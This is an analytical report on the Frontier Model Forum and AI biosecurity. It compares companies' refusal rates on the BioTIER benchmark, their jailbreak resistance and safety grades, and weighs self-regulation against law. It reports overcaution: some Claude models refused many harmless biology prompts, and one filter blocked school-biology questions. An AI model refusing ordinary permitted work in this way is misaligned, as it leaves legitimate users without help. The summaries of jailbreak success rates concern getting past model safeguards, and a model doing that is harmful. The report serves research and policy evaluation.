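SecureBio's benchmark BioTIER measures whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions and whether it answers harmless ones. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three tiers. SecureBio thinks models should refuse the 249 highest-risk prompts for almost everyone, and answer the 149 on dual-use research only for verified scientists. The other 144 are harmless, although some are borderline, and a model should answer them all.

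In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave the prompts to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each. This table shows each developer's best score on the 398 prompts in the upper two tiers.

| Developer | Forum member? | Hazardous prompts refused | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 96.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 76.1% | o3-pro |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 73.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
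| Meta | Yes | Below 30% | Llama 3.3 70B |
| xAI | No | 80.2% | Grok 4.20 |
| Z.ai | No | 33.4% | GLM 5.2 |
| Alibaba | No | 30% to 33% | A recent Qwen model |
| Moonshot | No | Below 30% | A Kimi K2 model |
| DeepSeek | No | Below 30% | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Mistral | No | 10.2% | A recent Mistral model |

Three of the four members refused more than 70% of the hazardous prompts, and five of the six non-members refused about a third or less. Much of this gap comes from how companies release their models. Most of the non-members publish models that anyone can download, and every downloadable model in the test refused fewer than half of the prompts. OpenAI's downloadable models refused 47.1% and 37.1%. xAI, a non-member, runs its Grok models itself, and its best refusal rate was higher than those of three members. The only Meta model tested was an old downloadable one, and the test included no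 models from Amazon or Microsoft.

Membership is also a poor guide to how an individual model handles hazardous prompts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the hazardous prompts and Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%, because Anthropic had turned on its ASL-3 protections only for Opus. Google helped found the Forum in 2023, yet its 2025 Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9% to 12%. Refusal rates seem to depend far more on whether a company has decided that a particular model may be dangerous than on whether the company is a member.

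A middling score may reflect a deliberate policy, since a model that refused every highest-risk prompt and answered every dual-use one would score 63%. BioTIER also does not measure whether an answer is accurate or useful, so a low score does not show that a model would help an attacker.

### Changes after release

Marshall and colleagues retested one leading model from each of four developers on 2 July 2026, with the same prompts and grading.

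| Model | Forum member? | Refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | No | 80.2% | 68.0% |

The three members' average rose by 4.4 points, from 69.2% to 73.6%, while xAI's score fell by 12.2 points. The difference between these changes, almost 17 points in a matter of weeks, is not good evidence that membership had an effect, because the members' scores moved in different directions and a single company is too small a comparison group. In May, a comparison of the same four models would have suggested that membership made companies worse.

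Gemini's refusals in May all came from the model itself, but by July almost all came from a filter outside it, so Google had probably added or tightened one. The scores don't show why. Google could have been responding to a warning from another member, a new law, or a bad result in its own tests.

In February 2026, the Forum announced shared datasets and guidance for dual-use biology requests. If members had begun applying a common standard, their models should refuse similar questions. Five months later, the three members' scores still ranged from 52% to 95%, and Anthropic's models refused more conceptual questions than other developers' models, which mainly refused practical ones. The companies may not have applied the guidance yet, or it may allow for such differences.

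### What strictness costs

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's strictest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused more hazardous prompts than any other model, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. It probably refuses ordinary biology questions less often than this suggests, because ten of the 24 harmless subjects were deliberately chosen to be close to hazardous ones, and its refusals of harmless prompts were concentrated in those ten.

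SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports newer figures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, and it refused about 99% of the hazardous ones throughout. xAI's Grok 4.7 answered 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts, but its refusals of hazardous ones fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% in early November. A teacher might reasonably prefer Grok, while a biosecurity official might prefer Opus, so these results don't suggest that Forum members have found a better balance than outsiders.

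A test of AI agents also favoured xAI. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard. The 16 combinations of model and agent software tested refused 7% to 74% of the legitimate tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. In September 2026, xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* reported that Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% both at refusing hazardous tasks and at completing routine ones. xAI seems to have achieved this differently from other companies, since LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model's own reasoning, while the other models relied mostly on separate filters.

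Companies' descriptions of their own safeguards are a poor substitute for outside tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says the company's filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. On SecureBio's BioTIER test, the same model refused 80% of hazardous prompts at first and 68% later, although xAI may define "restricted" more narrowly than SecureBio does.

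### Resistance to determined users

BioTIER uses direct questions, but a model that refuses those may still give in to someone who tries to defeat its safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers this for biology in 54 models. It measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so lower is better. Three models that Forum members released in November 2026 had these results:

- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra: 2.9%
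- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol: 3.3%
- Google's Gemini 4 Neon: 6.2%

Attempts succeed about twice as often against Google's Gemini 4 Neon as against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference matters more for people who keep trying. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would succeed at least once about a quarter of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and almost half the time against Gemini 4 Neon, unless the company blocked them first.

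Gray Swan's November contest included models from companies outside the Forum, but Gray Swan does not present it as a biology test. Of the 24 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to defeat, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. The easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from the non-member Nvidia, at 11.4%. These results are consistent with members' models being harder to defeat, but the best and worst of 24 models are weak evidence about either group.

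FAR.AI's July results, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), don't split by Forum membership either. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 did not.

### Independent grades

Members do look consistently better than non-members in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators of safety practice. Like BioTIER, the index did not cover Amazon or Microsoft.

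| | Four Forum members | Five non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (maximum 4.3) | 1.32 (Meta) to 2.66 (Anthropic) | 0.33 (Mistral) to 0.88 (Z.ai) |
| Risk assessment | D+ to C+ | F to D− |
| Safety frameworks | C− to B− | F to D |

Members averaged 2.07 and non-members 0.64, and every member scored higher than every non-member. If membership were unrelated to the scores, the chance of such a split would be less than 1%.

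The connection between membership and higher scores doesn't show that membership caused them. The experts relied mainly on what companies disclose, so companies score higher partly for meeting the Forum's entry condition. All four members answered the institute's survey, but Z.ai was the only non-member that did. The overall scores also cover matters unrelated to biology, such as military work and the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute also has its own point of view, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk.

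Meta is a useful case because it joined the Forum after the founding companies. In December 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) still placed Meta among the weaker companies. Meta ranked sixth of eight, behind two non-members, a year and a half after joining. By July 2026 it had risen to fourth. Membership may take time to change what a company does, but Meta's fuller framework also came as legal deadlines approached in the US and Europe.

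The members' results were less impressive on biology. One reviewer praised Meta's framework for its threat modelling but judged it inadequate on chemical and biological risks. The index also found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models under review. Anthropic's virology trial was on Claude Mythos Preview, which was presumably not the model the reviewers assessed.

All four members had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause development on their own when a model came close to a dangerous level, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. They did this while they were members, so the Forum was at least not strong enough to prevent it, even though a body that brings competitors together should make such promises easier to keep, because each company can ask the others to do the same.

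Having a safety framework doesn't distinguish Forum members from other companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published one by December 2025: the Forum's six members, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

### Shared terms but no comparable results

The Forum published its taxonomy of biological tests in December 2024 and its brief on biological thresholds in May 2025. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that biological evaluations were still difficult to compare across companies because methods, baselines and reporting formats differed. It also found that companies paid less consistent attention to the risks of trusted access programmes, and that outsiders could see little of how companies responded to new findings.

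The finding also covers companies outside the Forum, so it doesn't prove that members differ from one another as much as other companies do. But the two system cards from September 2026 had the same problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI used different baselines for the same virology test. The Forum's definitions help a reader recognise that both companies are reporting a benchmark. To compare the results, the reader also needs a common baseline, a common rule for scoring refusals and an agreed meaning of "significant" uplift. The Forum's threshold brief left the baseline and the meaning of "significant" to each company.

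GovAI recommends that companies report uplift in a standard format and state what they will do when a model crosses each threshold. The Forum's members could do both without waiting for a regulator. If they did so before the EU required it, that would be good evidence that coordination can change what companies do.

In June 2026, Sudarshan and Righetti's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. The Forum had published a taxonomy of safeguards 11 months earlier, but it did not include a standard that safeguards had to meet.

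Some differences between tests have a good reason. For an internal test called Bio-Probe, quoted by Turner, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had GPT-6.2 Astra estimate which hypotheses the results would support. Because the results are private, a model can't have seen the answers during training, but other companies can't run the same test. The Forum could resolve this by having a trusted outside group hold the results and test every member's models on them.

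Secrecy makes the remaining differences harder to assess. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that the methods and results of most non-public evaluations are very opaque, and that information hazards probably don't fully explain this.

### Direct traces of the Forum's work

The clearest sign of coordination in company documents is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the AI Safety Fund supported. Anthropic and OpenAI report scores on it. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra on both the original and an updated version that is harder to pass by shortcuts, and the model scored about 61% on each. The Forum's money therefore helped produce a test that companies use to assess their models.

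xAI has cited SecureBio's tests too, and Beam's developer also used the virology test, although neither company is a member. A comparison of members with non-members would miss this benefit because both groups receive it. The companies might also have got a similar test without the Forum, perhaps later, since SecureBio has other funders.

The Forum's vocabulary is harder to trace. Many of its terms came from its members, so finding "capability threshold" or "safeguard" in a company's framework proves little. A more distinctive term would be better evidence, such as "maximal capability evaluation", the Forum's name for a test without safeguards. But Anthropic calls the model it uses for such tests "helpful-only", and SecureBio calls OpenAI's equivalent "railfree".

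SecureBio linked to the Forum's taxonomy of pre-deployment tests when it described its work on GPT-6.2 Astra. This is weak evidence that the Forum has influenced the companies, because SecureBio is a testing organisation that has received grants from the Forum. SecureBio reported its methods using AEF-1, a standard from a separate body, the AI Evaluator Forum.

Members' reports still varied widely after the Forum published its reporting tiers. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared what four companies disclosed about protections on models that might be dangerous in biology. Anthropic and OpenAI outlined their filters and gave decent evidence that the filters worked. Google DeepMind gave almost no information, which made it more like xAI than like the other two members.

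The Forum has reported that shared information led to safety improvements, but it hasn't identified any. SecureBio's warning to OpenAI about an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates the evidence needed to support such a claim. Refusals on the same test rose from 2.1% before the warning to 100% in the updated version, so the warning very likely caused the change. SecureBio is an outside tester, however, and nothing in its account suggests that the Forum was involved.

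### Other explanations

Staff move between AI companies and take their methods with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which may help explain why the two companies' frameworks have so much in common. But their models refuse very different shares of BioTIER's prompts, so this shared background hasn't led the companies to adopt the same policy. Someone could test this explanation further by comparing researchers' public career histories with when companies adopted particular tests.

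Government institutes also commission biological tests from organisations such as SecureBio. In February, SecureBio (2026) announced its work for the EU's AI Office as part of a group led by FAR.AI. The group also includes GovAI and Nemesys Insights, which developed the bacterial benchmark for the Forum's fund. Since the same few organisations work for the Forum, the companies and governments, any of these three could have commissioned a new test that appears in a system card.

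Law explains the timing of some changes better than the Forum does. xAI, which is outside the Forum, dated its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) 31 December 2025, the day before California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect. In it, xAI accepts that models without safeguards could lower the barrier for people seeking to do serious harm, which is close to the concern behind the Forum's non-expert uplift threshold. Law can't explain everything, though. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a draft of the EU's code with what companies already did voluntarily, and some of those practices were years old.

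Larger companies can also more easily afford controlled studies and filters, and the Forum's members include some of the richest companies in the world. But a rich company still has to decide to pay for good safeguards. Google was just as rich when its Gemini 2.5 models refused about a tenth of the hazardous prompts, and Meta still scores well below Anthropic, a much younger company. Alibaba is rich too, and it received an F for risk assessment.

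The evidence is consistent with a modest role for the Forum. It has helped pay for tests that members and outsiders use, and it may have sped up the exchange of ideas that were already spreading through staff, testers and governments. No public measurement shows a distinct benefit from membership.

### What the Forum could publish to settle the matter

The Forum could start by recording each member's practices before it issues new guidance. For its multilingual brief of July 2026, for example, it could publish, without naming companies, how many members had separate search baselines for each language when the brief came out and how many have them a year later. A member that changed its practice could say whether the main reason was the brief, a law or something else.

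Refusal rates on the shared biology dataset would be even more useful. Every six months, the Forum could publish the share of hazardous requests each member's models refused and the share of harmless ones they answered, and invite several non-members to take the same test. The results would show whether members are becoming more alike and whether they are improving faster than non-members.

The Forum could also run a small experiment the next time it has non-urgent material to share, such as a dataset for training filters. It could choose three members at random to receive the material three months before the other three, and test all six companies' models throughout. If the material made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 20 chance that the three early companies improved the most. Urgent warnings should still go to all six companies at once.

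## Reputation, lobbying and the effect on regulation

The Forum could affect what governments do even if it has changed little inside its member companies. Legislators have less reason to pass a law if they believe the companies have biological risk under control. Critics therefore fear that self-regulation keeps laws from passing, while defenders hope it gives legislators something workable to copy.

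### The critics' case

Critics have argued since the Forum began that its member companies are trying to avoid regulation. In July 2023, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the Financial Times that the companies were doing this by asserting that they could regulate themselves.

A common objection is that companies should not write their own rules. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, FAR.AI and others in asking Senate leaders to have the government set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). The signatories accepted that voluntary agreements had made the companies' work more visible, but said the companies decide how far those agreements go. The letter is about advanced AI in general, but companies have this freedom in biology too, where each Forum member decides for itself what counts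 as "significant" uplift.

Voluntary agreements with the government can still leave most decisions to companies. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, discusses the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed in October 2026. The accord calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight, but companies largely decide what these involve and when a risk is serious enough to act on. Panjabi proposes that the government agree in advance on specific warning signs and a response to each. One sign would be evidence that someone without advanced training had used AI to solve a laboratory problem that previously required expert judgment. To detect this, Panjabi wants independent evaluators to test models before release, because voluntary disclosure by companies is not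 enough.

Critics also see membership of a voluntary body as an easy way to look responsible. In economic theory, membership signals that a company is careful only if joining is harder for careless companies. The Forum's fee, probably about $500,000 a year, is trivial for any of the six members. Its entry conditions, such as publishing safety guidelines, are somewhat more demanding. But California law now requires large developers to publish similar documents whether or not they join, so membership distinguishes a company less than it did in 2023.

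A voluntary scheme can also leave the public worse off by making a law less likely. In a hypothetical case, a law would cost the industry $100 million and has a 50% chance of passing. A voluntary scheme costs $10 million and lowers that chance to 30%. The industry's expected cost, including the scheme, falls from $50 million to $40 million, so the companies gain even if they don't care about safety.

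For the public, suppose the law would prevent 80% of some harm, and the scheme would prevent 20% if there were no law.

| | Chance of a law | Harm prevented, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No voluntary scheme | 50% | 40% |
| Scheme that prevents 20% of the harm | 30% | 38% |
| Scheme that prevents 30% of the harm | 30% | 45% |
| Scheme that prevents 20% and doesn't affect the law | 50% | 50% |

The weaker scheme does some good, but it harms the public slightly overall because it displaces something better. If it had no effect on the chance of a law, the public would gain from it, however weak it was. Much of the dispute about the Forum is therefore about whether it makes laws less likely.

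### The defence

Defenders of voluntary bodies reply that legislation is too slow for AI. Anthropic rewrote the rules for Claude Fable 5's biology filter within months of the model's launch, and a statute that fixed the original rules would have kept the filter blocking questions about school biology. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also describes politics as slow compared with AI, but it argues that Congress should therefore act sooner rather than leave the matter to companies.

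Another argument for letting the companies decide is that their staff know how the models work and can test them before anyone else has access. This expertise is a good reason for governments to consult the companies, but a weak reason to leave the decisions to them. The US has a nuclear regulator even though nuclear operators know their own reactors best.

The best argument for self-regulation is that legislators can turn voluntary practices into law after companies have found out what works. The early years of self-regulation would then be a trial period. Older industries provide some evidence on whether, and under what conditions, companies improve during such a period.

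### Chemical plants without sanctions

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which began in Canada. The main US trade association adopted it in 1988. Members agreed to follow codes on subjects such as pollution and plant safety, but at first they assessed their own compliance.

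Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took the emissions that US plants had reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. This showed how a company performed relative to its peers when it joined and afterwards.

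King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme, and that members then improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. Emissions were falling across the industry, so comparing members' emissions before and after they joined would have made the programme look successful.

Later research found mixed results. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger adjusted for differences between the companies that joined and those that did not, and still found that members' plants had about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. But their companion study found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. One possible explanation is that an accident is expensive for a plant's owner and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

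A biological attack that investigators traced to an AI model would be more like an accident in this respect, which is somewhat encouraging for the Forum. But chemical companies can learn from many small accidents, while attempts to build biological weapons are rare. The Forum's entry conditions also make it less likely than Responsible Care to attract the worst companies, but they don't prevent a member from slowing its safety work after it joins.

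### Nuclear plants with a regulator behind them

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. INPO sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect every plant about once every two years. It grades each plant and shares the grade with the heads of the other companies, so a poorly run plant embarrasses its chief executive in front of peers.

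Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed that another serious accident at one plant could ruin them all. The law also requires the operators of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. The industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums.

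Peer pressure from INPO sometimes needed the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting it to change. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

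The evidence that INPO itself improved safety is weaker than this history suggests. Every US operator of a nuclear power plant joined, so researchers have no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which may account for some of the improvement. Still, INPO had features that Responsible Care lacked in the 1990s, and the Forum lacks most of them now.

| | Does it inspect members? | What happens to a bad performer? | Who stands behind it? |
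|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | No | No explicit sanction | Environmental regulators, who did not enforce its codes |
| INPO | Yes, at every plant | Pressure from peers and higher premiums | A regulator that can shut a plant |
| The Forum | No | No published sanction | New laws in the EU and California, which do not enforce its briefs |

INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, keeps its grades from the public, so the Forum's secrecy about biological risk doesn't by itself rule out effective self-regulation. It matters more whether someone with the power to act sees the results. The US chemical industry's association seems to have learned a similar lesson, since it later required outside auditors to certify its members.

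After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that oil drilling companies create a safety institute like INPO. It considered the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote many of the industry's standards, unsuitable for the role because it was also the industry's main lobbyist. The Forum's policy against lobbying avoids the most obvious form of this conflict of interest. But several of its directors run policy or public affairs at their companies, so they have a professional interest in what legislators think of the industry.

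### What the Forum has asked governments for

The Frontier Model Forum had sent the US government five written comments by the end of July 2026, according to its list of publications, each in response to an agency's request or draft. In December 2024, the Forum answered questions from the US AI Safety Institute about chemical and biological AI models, including biological tools. In March 2025, it responded to the White House's request for ideas for a national AI Action Plan.

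The list contains no comment to the EU, California or New York, all of which have passed laws on frontier models. The Forum may have spoken to officials there privately, but on the public record it has given technical advice to federal agencies and has not campaigned against any of these laws.

Meserole began his June 2026 testimony by promising not to advocate specific policies, but he went on to ask for stronger information-sharing channels and clearer legal guidance. Both requests were reasonable, and granting them would not force AI companies to do anything. It would also strengthen the role of the Forum, which runs one of the existing channels. Advice like this can suit an organisation's members even when the organisation follows a policy against lobbying.

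In his testimony, Meserole told Congress that the Forum and its members had "allocated more than $10 million" to AI security research and to evaluations. That figure matches the initial size of the AI Safety Fund, and four of the fund's eight donors were philanthropists. A legislator who heard only the testimony could reasonably think the companies had paid the full amount.

Meserole also argued that the models' new cyberattack abilities followed a long-standing trend, and that policymakers were caught off guard because few of them knew about it. This supports the case for better information channels, but it also reflects poorly on the existing ones, including the Forum, which had been trying to inform policymakers for almost three years.

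### What its members have asked for

The Forum's members lobby, and they often disagree. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for certain catastrophes. After the bill was amended, Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in March 2025, the day before the Forum sent its response on the AI Action Plan.

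The differences were still visible in June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for federal law eight days apart. OpenAI's would prevent states from making their own rules for frontier models (preemption). The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI for describing preemption in far more detail than risk measurement, thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress enacted preemption first, states would lose these powers before a federal system existed to replace them.

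In a later document, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release. It also supports "harmonized" transparency rules, which could mean similar rules in every state or a single federal law that overrides state rules.

Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay dangerous models. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the use of AI to speed up AI development. They would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei thinks stricter rules might be needed if the threat grows.

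Such disagreements give the Forum a practical reason to stay neutral. Its directors represent six companies, and it could hardly campaign for or against a law on which those companies disagree. Its silence is therefore poor evidence of whether the industry accepts or opposes regulation.

### The letter on DNA synthesis

In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed an open letter asking Congress to require DNA sellers to screen their orders. This was the most prominent joint request by Forum members on biology. The three companies make up half of the Forum's membership, but its publications list has no entry about the letter, and no public record shows that the Forum organised it.

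Congress has done little since the executives signed the letter. A bipartisan Senate bill to expand screening had not moved since January when Panjabi wrote about it in October, four months after the signing.

A sceptic might say that the signatories want Congress to regulate somebody else. AI companies would avoid new duties and could point to the letter as proof of concern. They also have a good biosecurity reason to prefer this law, since screening works whichever AI model an attacker used.

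Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so the letter is weak evidence for one over the other. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company sincerely wants regulation. If 90% of sincere companies would sign such a letter, and 80% of companies that want regulation only for others would also sign, a signature raises the chance of sincerity to about 53%.

A company's position on laws that would bind it is better evidence of its motives. Anthropic has asked for tests that could keep its own models off the market, so the sceptical explanation fits Anthropic poorly. OpenAI has also asked for evaluations of its own models, but along with protection from state laws.

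### Voluntary promises become law

Laws on frontier models have passed in Europe and the US despite the Forum's existence, and they now require much of what companies used to promise voluntarily.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force; the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
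| Main duties | Assess and reduce severe risks, including CBRN; report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers, who can show how they comply by signing the voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. Five of the Forum's members signed the code when it appeared in 2025. Meta, also a member, refused, which is another sign that membership doesn't produce a common position on regulation.

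All three laws draw considerably on company practice, since companies published the first safety frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates the overlap. It is a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the safety chapter of the EU code and secondarily on what real companies' policies had in common.

Provisions that came from the Forum specifically are harder to find in the laws, because its briefs on frameworks mostly recorded what members already did. But SB 53 could give the Forum influence, because it requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". A company could cite the Forum's reporting tiers or its biological thresholds as such practices. That would fulfil the defenders' hope that voluntary work becomes part of the law. Critics would object that six companies had partly defined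 their own legal duty by consensus.

The laws also influence the companies. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI used nearly the same numbers when it lowered its threshold for severe harm in May 2026. The statute thus changed the text of a Forum member's framework, and nobody has shown that any of the Forum's briefs has done the same.

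A drawback of making promises enforceable is that a careful lawyer may advise a company to promise less. California can fine a company that breaks its own published framework. This risk might help explain why, by July 2026, several Forum members had weakened their commitments to pause development, although competition between them is at least as good an explanation.

Much depends on how the state laws are enforced. Ziosi et al. (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the US and abroad. Congress could also override the state laws. A House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, June 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers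 of advanced AI.

The draft became the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which LawAI, a legal research organisation, called a comprehensive safety bill. LawAI said companies might also want a federal law, because without one officials may act against a model under powers not designed for AI, and the developer gets no due process.

### A standards body without a regulator

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have tentatively named their planned organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors and turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices.

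金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) traces the plan for SAFA, an AI safety standards body, to 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modelled on FINRA. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming its chief executive. They were still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

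SAFA reportedly came about because the government did not act, though critics could easily take it as proof that companies create institutions to keep the government out. Stan noted that the three companies first wanted federal oversight and gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李 adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. One Forum member had therefore helped to block oversight that three others wanted. 李 also reports that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

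The comparison with FINRA also makes the plan look stronger than it is. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and has to approve most of its rules. SAFA as planned would have no such agency above it, and a company that disliked its decisions could presumably leave. SAFA would inspect more than the Forum does but lack the outside authority that made owners listen to INPO.

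SAFA's coverage could be another weakness. According to 李, it would probably not assess Meta or many developers of downloadable models at first, though it might later if their models became capable enough. Leaving out these developers would be a serious gap for biosecurity because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. Some people in the industry also fear that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, particularly those that release their models openly.

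Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global affairs when the company joined the Forum, has also criticised the idea that AI companies can police themselves.

### Proposals for a federal law

By the autumn of 2026, much of the debate in Washington had moved from whether to have a federal AI law to what it should contain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government stop unsafe releases, but would also override state laws. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles for governing frontier AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). On 19 November, three House members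 from both parties released an outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

In November, Amodei also expanded Anthropic's proposals in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training as well as risky releases. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

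Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules or the agency meant to restrain it. Sacks thinks that a leading company wants regulation because it would benefit from it, whereas Bender thought that the companies wanted to avoid regulation.

The revenue and spending limits in Anthropic's June proposal are some evidence against Sacks, because they exempt small companies and would leave the costs mainly to Anthropic and its largest rivals. But a rule can still favour the biggest of the companies it covers. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and only 0.1% for one earning $50 billion. The accusation of regulatory capture would also be much stronger if the companies, rather than a public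 agency, set the thresholds and employed the evaluators.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal with no named author, would give federal agencies six months to publish a common scale of AI hazards, including weapons of mass destruction, with the safeguards required at each level. Independent federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities. The proposal cites the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants as precedents.

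Of these plans, this one comes closest to supplying what made INPO effective, because outsiders would inspect companies while there was still time to fix a problem. Its liability provisions are narrower. They appear in a section on military and intelligence uses, so they might not apply to a company whose public chatbot had helped someone make a biological weapon.

The hazard scale would also be harder to write than the nuclear scale it is based on. The US Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which inspectors can measure. There is no similar measure of how much an AI model would help a novice with biology. The agencies would have to choose a baseline and decide how much uplift is "significant", which the Forum's members have not managed to agree on.
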